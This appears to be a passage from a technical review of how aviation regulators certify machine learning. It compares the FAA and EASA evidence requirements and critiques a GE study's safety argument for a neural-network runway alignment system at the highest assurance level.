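| **Behaviour** | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Daedalean's system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway |
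| **Expected error** | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | A median error of 17.3 pixels on runways left out of training |
| **Level of confidence** | A statistical measure of how good the model's output is | 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 0.54 per cent after 552 independent passes |
| **Sensitivity** | How much the output changes when the input changes | Whether a label survives a change of 1/255 in each pixel |
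| **Data completeness** | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | 552 runway sign images for 1,296 combinations of conditions |

These measurements are suitable for assessing compliance and robustness, but none of them replaces traceability. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the roadmap calls for AI decisions to be traceable to requirements.

The FAA's definition of behaviour is too broad because it counts every output inside the operational design domain as intended, including wrong ones. SMIRK's failures to identify the road worker and the faulty braking network's needless braking at 100 metres both happened inside the domain. DO-178C reviewers would call the needless braking an unintended function, but the FAA's definition counts it only as error, which an average can hide if the fault affects few test inputs.

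### Process evidence and product evidence

The FAA objects that the joint standard emphasises the development process more than evaluation of the deployed product. EASA's concept paper has a similar balance. By a rough count, only 11 of the 46 objectives under its four prefixes involve measuring what a trained or deployed network does. The others mostly concern plans, requirements, data and records.

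DO-178C also controls the process, but its process includes human review of the design, which learning assurance can't offer. Because of this difference, the FAA isn't necessarily applying a stricter standard to machine learning. SMIRK's developers worked through all six stages of a careful method, and the problem with the road worker still appeared only in the test counts.

The committee defends its approach on the grounds that hazard assessment comes first, the worst hazards are out of scope, models stop learning before they enter service, and the objectives become more demanding as the possible harm increases. It also calls the standard performance-based because system-level requirements govern performance and data quality. These are reasons to expect limited harm from a bad network, but they don't show that a particular network is good.

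EASA has the stronger argument, which is that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it. Daedalean's results support this, because its landing network did far better on familiar approaches than on new runways. Someone with only the deployed network and one of its scores couldn't tell whether the score came from images of familiar approaches or new runways. The records of where the images came from show which score applies to a new airport. The FAA accepts part of this argument by listing data completeness, which is a property of the data that no one can measure from the deployed model alone.

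Process evidence is much weaker when it has to replace measurements that nobody can make, as when a failure is too rare to test for. An applicant may want to argue that careful development makes such a failure unlikely. Applicants can argue this for conventional software because DO-178C and its predecessors have a long service record. Learning assurance has almost no such record, and no one yet knows how much a well-run data process lowers a network's failure rate. The authorities therefore have good reason to keep the limit at Level C until they have that experience.

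The FAA is therefore right to insist on evidence about the deployed model, but it also needs process records to interpret its measurements. A standard could require both by tying each record to a measurement. For example, a developer would submit the model's score on the test airports along with proof that those airports were absent from training.

Until the authorities agree, a manufacturer selling in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that this could make some systems too expensive to certify. Their companies would benefit from a single approval, but preparing two sets would add real costs, much of them for presenting the same test results in two ways.

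## An FAA study of a runway alignment system at the highest assurance level

EASA will not yet accept machine learning above Level C, and the draft joint standard has the same limit. The FAA has sponsored research by General Electric (GE) companies into what an applicant would have to argue at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that uses neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The report, published in July, is not FAA policy.

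The team used a weighted score to pick this system from four candidates. An existing AI implementation, the complexity of the AI and the chance of publishing the results each had a weight of 9. The maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of zero, which helps explain why the study has much more argument than evidence.

### Three cameras and a borrowed network

The system could serve as a backup if the pilots were incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. Cameras on the nose, left wing and right wing each feed a separate perception subsystem. Each subsystem has an input filter, which should block images unlike the training data, and a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line. The flight management system (FMS) combines the three pairs of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. A pilot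 can override the autopilot in one version, and the other has no human supervisor. The team assumed Level A for both.

They borrowed the network from earlier academic research. Its developers had collected images in the X-Plane 11 simulator from a Cessna 208B moving along one runway at Grant County International Airport. They wanted a network small enough to analyse with the verification tool Marabou, so they simplified each image:

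1. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. They resized the picture to 128 by 256 pixels and removed the colour.
3. They divided it into 128 squares and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each.
4. They shifted all 128 values so that their average was 0.5.

The values pass through layers of 16, 8 and 8 units to the two outputs. This appears to be the design of TinyNet, the small substitute for Boeing's taxiing network.

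All the images came from a camera on the right wing, so they don't show how well a network would work with the nose or left-wing camera. The collection is called a taxi data set, and landing is a different task.

### Performance in daylight and at night

The developers trained four networks on one condition each and a fifth on all four conditions. Each condition supplied about 45,000 training images and 6,600 test images. The table gives the loss, a combined average of the squared errors in the two outputs, so lower is better.

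| Training images | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Morning** | 2.32 | 4.74 | 2.94 | 103.40 |
| **Afternoon** | 3.91 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
| **Overcast** | 2.62 | 3.88 | 1.17 | 78.47 |
| **Night** | 69.61 | 71.08 | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| **All four** | 3.23 | 3.73 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

The three networks trained in daylight have a loss at night that is 21 to 67 times their loss in the conditions they were trained on. These are the most useful numbers in the table for a safety assessor, because they show how much the loss can rise when the training data omit a condition.

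The GE team used the fifth network. Paul and colleagues say its results show that it can generalise across conditions, but it had trained on all four, so the test did not measure how it would perform in a fifth, such as snow. Its loss at night is still four to six times its loss in daylight.

The losses are hard to relate to safety. If each loss is the squared error in metres plus the squared error in degrees, the average night loss of 15.74 means that the typical position error could be up to 4 metres. Up to 15.7 per cent of night images could have errors of more than 10 metres, since a 10-metre error alone adds 100 to an image's loss. The true share is probably much lower, but the team didn't publish the largest error or the number of dangerous errors.

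Level A would require far more evidence than this. Even if all 26,396 test images were independent and the network had passed on every one, the test would rule out only failure rates above about one in 8,800 images, with 95 per cent confidence. That is far short of the usual target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The test images also cover only one runway, so they count as a single sample for any claim about other runways.

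### Three properties in place of a list of objectives

The GE team did not try to take the network through DO-178C's objectives one by one. *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (Pham, 2023) gives the agency's view that this would not be enough, because developers can use DO-178C to verify that the code represents the network's calculation, but not that the weights satisfy the functional requirements. Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, planned to focus certification on three Overarching Properties instead.

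These properties grew out of an FAA workshop in December 2015. The table below paraphrases their definitions from *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), and its last column lists the nearest equivalents in DO-178C.

| Property | Meaning | How DO-178C pursues the same aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | The recorded requirements correctly and completely express what the stakeholders need, including what regulations and the safety assessment call for | Review of requirements |
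| **Correctness** | The product does what the recorded requirements say, under foreseeable operating conditions | Reviews and tests of design and code |
| **Innocuity** | Any part of the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable impact | Upward tracing and structural coverage |

If a product has all three properties, the authority can approve it. Holloway acknowledges that this assumes the three are enough, which nobody has conclusively demonstrated. He treats whether a particular product has them as a separate question.

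The working group that developed the properties spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for the second question. The group found flaws in those criteria through case studies, so it turned to explicit arguments, in which the applicant writes down why the product has each property and the authority judges the reasoning.

### The argument for innocuity

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify which parts of it the requirements don't call for. The GE team therefore argues by contradiction:

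1. Suppose that some part of the network component could have an unacceptable impact.
2. The behaviour that causes this impact is a failure condition, and the component's safety assessment has identified it (premise C1).
3. A requirement on the component, or on the equipment that receives its output, mitigates that failure condition (premise C2).
4. The component and the receiving equipment both meet their requirements.
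5. The impact therefore cannot occur, which contradicts the first step.

The reasoning is valid, so its strength depends on the evidence for steps 2 to 4. A reviewer confirms for C1 that the safety assessment has identified every failure condition, and for C2 that a requirement addresses each one. Step 4 needs test results for the component and a separate certification of the FMS.

Most of the original problem remains in C1. Upward tracing can expose a function that nobody had thought of, but C1 requires reviewers to think of the harmful behaviour first and then confirm that the list is complete. An earlier report from the same project, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), called this "an ad-hoc solution". In 2026 the team conceded that it is hard to prove such a list complete, and said that its own list of six failure conditions, at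 all levels of the system, was not exhaustive.

C1 is much easier to satisfy under a broader reading, which the team's definition allows because it counts any network behaviour that can lead to a failure higher up, including an ordinary mistake on an unfamiliar image. The network outputs only two numbers, so whatever its weights contain, it can cause harm only through a wrong position, a wrong heading, or a late or missing output. But C2 then has to cover every wrong output, whatever the cause. The network cannot detect its own errors, so the FMS has to do most of that work.

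### Evidence for the eleven premises

The 2026 report doesn't prescribe evidence for any premise. The 2023 report prescribed evidence for a Level D system, a battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power supply. The table combines that evidence with the 2026 report's wider version of C2.

| Premise | Evidence at Level D | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| **A1.** The requirements cover the stakeholders' constraints | Review of the requirements | Human review |
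| **A2.** The requirements are verifiable | Review of the qualification plan | Human review |
| **A3.** The development data contain no malicious or incorrect examples | None required | Quality of the data |
| **A4.** The design deals with abnormal inputs | Review of the requirements and design | Human review |
| **B1.** Developers used the intended data to build the network | None required | Control of the training process |
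| **B2.** The qualification data represent the foreseeable operating conditions | Review of the data | Human review |
| **B3 and B4.** The component and its implementation meet the requirements | Test results | Data set testing |
| **B5.** The implementation handles abnormal inputs | Robustness test results | Data set testing |
| **C1.** The safety assessment identifies every failure condition | Review of the assessment | Hazard analysis |
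| **C2.** Requirements mitigate every failure condition | Review of the requirements against the assessment | Hazard analysis, and an assumption that the FMS meets its requirements |

The argument also assumes that the camera units process images in exactly the same way during development, qualification and flight.

Six of the eleven premises rest on people reading documents or data, and three rest on tests. The remaining two, A3 and B1, did not apply at Level D because the team treats development data as roughly equivalent to low-level requirements, which DO-178C does not require anyone to review at that level. Both would apply at Level A, but they concern the data and the training process. No premise requires anyone to show that the trained weights are accurate, consistent or traceable. The argument therefore replaces the design review with claims about data, hazards and other equipment,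 without supplying the evidence that the review would have given.

The study doesn't yet support the testing premises either. The team requires qualification data that developers have never used, but it has published losses only from development and no qualification results.

### Requirements for a component that nobody can read

Since the team could not trace requirements to parts of the network, it worked backward from hazards. Misleading position data could cause incorrect steering, and a network that fails on slightly distorted images could produce misleading position data. The team wrote a derived requirement to counter this network failure. An engineer can follow the chain from the aircraft to the training data, but not to the weights.

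| Level | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | The perception subsystem computes the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's during approach and landing | The distance from the centre line, and how accurate the angle must be |
| **High-level** | The network computes that angle when it receives a filtered image | The same two points, and what the filter must block |
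| **Low-level** | The training data include every known kind of non-adversarial variation that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions | Unknown variations, and whether the network copes with the known ones |
| **FMS** | The FMS announces a failure when all three sets of values disagree for ten cycles in a row | Networks that make the same mistake, and who steers after the announcement |

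A network that measured the heading perfectly but placed the aircraft 10 metres from its true position could still satisfy the first two requirements. Those requirements also cover the approach, which the report defines as ending before touchdown, but all the images show an aircraft on the ground. Reviewers could find these mistakes because the requirements are ordinary text. They could also notice that the formal description of the design gives the input filter the same identifier as the network.

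The low-level requirement differs from a DO-178C low-level requirement because it is a rule about training data, and a programmer cannot write source code from it. Reviewers can check whether the data follows the rule, but a network trained on tilted images can still fail on them. The team calls this requirement notional and does not assess its quality in the study.

The requirement on the FMS matters most, because it has to catch the errors that the network cannot. Suppose the aircraft is exactly on the centre line and the networks report these distances from it, in metres:

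| Nose | Left wing | Right wing | Does the FMS have to announce a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | Yes, after ten cycles |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | No, and a majority vote would give the right answer |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | No, and a majority vote would give the wrong answer |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | No |

The last two rows matter because redundant networks can fail together, and darkness or glare would affect all three cameras at once. The team doesn't specify how the FMS should choose between the values, how far apart they must be to count as disagreeing, or how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle lasted one second, the interval at which the simulator captured images, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres before the announcement.

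An announcement also doesn't steer the aircraft, and the team's hazard assessment rates both incorrect steering and loss of steering as catastrophic. If the FMS detects a disagreement and stops using the networks, it replaces incorrect steering with loss of steering unless a pilot takes over, and in the version without a human supervisor, nobody is there to do so. Similarly, if fog makes all three input filters reject their images, the FMS receives no position data, and none of the four requirements covers that case.

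### Hybrid certification

In the team's hybrid certification, the Overarching Properties apply to the network and its input filter. Existing standards can cover the rest: DO-178C for conventional software, DO-254 for electronic hardware and ARP4754A for the aircraft system. This split limits the new method to the component that needs it, in line with FAA policy, though an applicant may also use the properties for the conventional parts.

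The GE arrangement also puts image processing outside the part that the properties cover, whereas the machine-learning constituent that SAE International and EUROCAE propose includes it. Because this processing reduces a whole picture to 128 numbers, the arrangement works only if somebody checks that the camera units and the network fit together.

The output-side boundary is more troublesome. DO-178C takes the ten-cycle rule as given because it is a system requirement, and Holloway's text likewise places safety assessment outside the Overarching Properties. The decision therefore falls to the system safety engineers, who would have to show that the three networks are rarely wrong together, using a failure rate for each network and a measure of how often failures coincide.

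Paul and colleagues list the first of these as an unsolved problem. They ask how to quantify a model's failure probability, as engineers already do for sensors, and how to detect its failures in flight. C2 depends on answers to both questions. They also ask how to define abnormal data for an input filter, on which A4 and B5 depend, and how to test whether a data set is representative, which B2 requires. Finally, they ask whether the arguments can include some explanation of the network's design. They want to try the method on more systems to find gaps in the premises, and they say they cannot yet rigorously validate the arguments.

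Working through a system whose failure could kill people did improve the method. It led the team to state assumptions about image processing and to let requirements on other equipment count towards innocuity. The simpler battery monitor had led to neither change.

### Criticism and defence of the properties

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the three properties are too abstract for applicants to act on as a complete means of compliance. It describes this as an opportunity to define more specific properties for machine learning. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) repeats the objection and adds that a model could remain a black box under this approach. The applicant has to demonstrate robustness or provide an explanation only if the safety assessment or the component's specification requires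 it.

In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway (2025) reply that the properties are deliberately abstract so that they can apply to technologies that have no standard. Under DO-178C, an applicant negotiates how to meet agreed objectives, whereas an applicant using the properties must also propose and justify the objectives. Daw and Holloway consider this necessary when experts don't yet agree what the objectives should be.

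This is a good answer to the criticism that the approach is too abstract, but it gives the authority a difficult job. Two applicants with similar networks could propose different objectives, and assessors would have to judge both without a common list. The GE study shows how much can then depend on one weak premise.

Daw and Holloway also cite case studies, including five on AI systems, as evidence that the properties are practical. For one of these, GE's battery monitor, they report that the developers established innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness because of doubts about whether the data were representative. They take this as a sign that the properties can expose gaps in assurance. The GE team describes the same work more favourably, as showing that its approach was viable. But the team's 2023 argument makes innocuity depend on correctness, so doubt about correctness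 should have left innocuity in doubt too.

Daw and Holloway respond to the black-box objection by arguing that robustness and the required degree of generalisation belong in the requirements, under intent. Developers must then justify how they achieve them, under correctness. This would work if applicants wrote such requirements and authorities insisted on them, but GE's four example requirements contain no limit on the network's error, no required performance on unfamiliar runways and no demand for an explanation.
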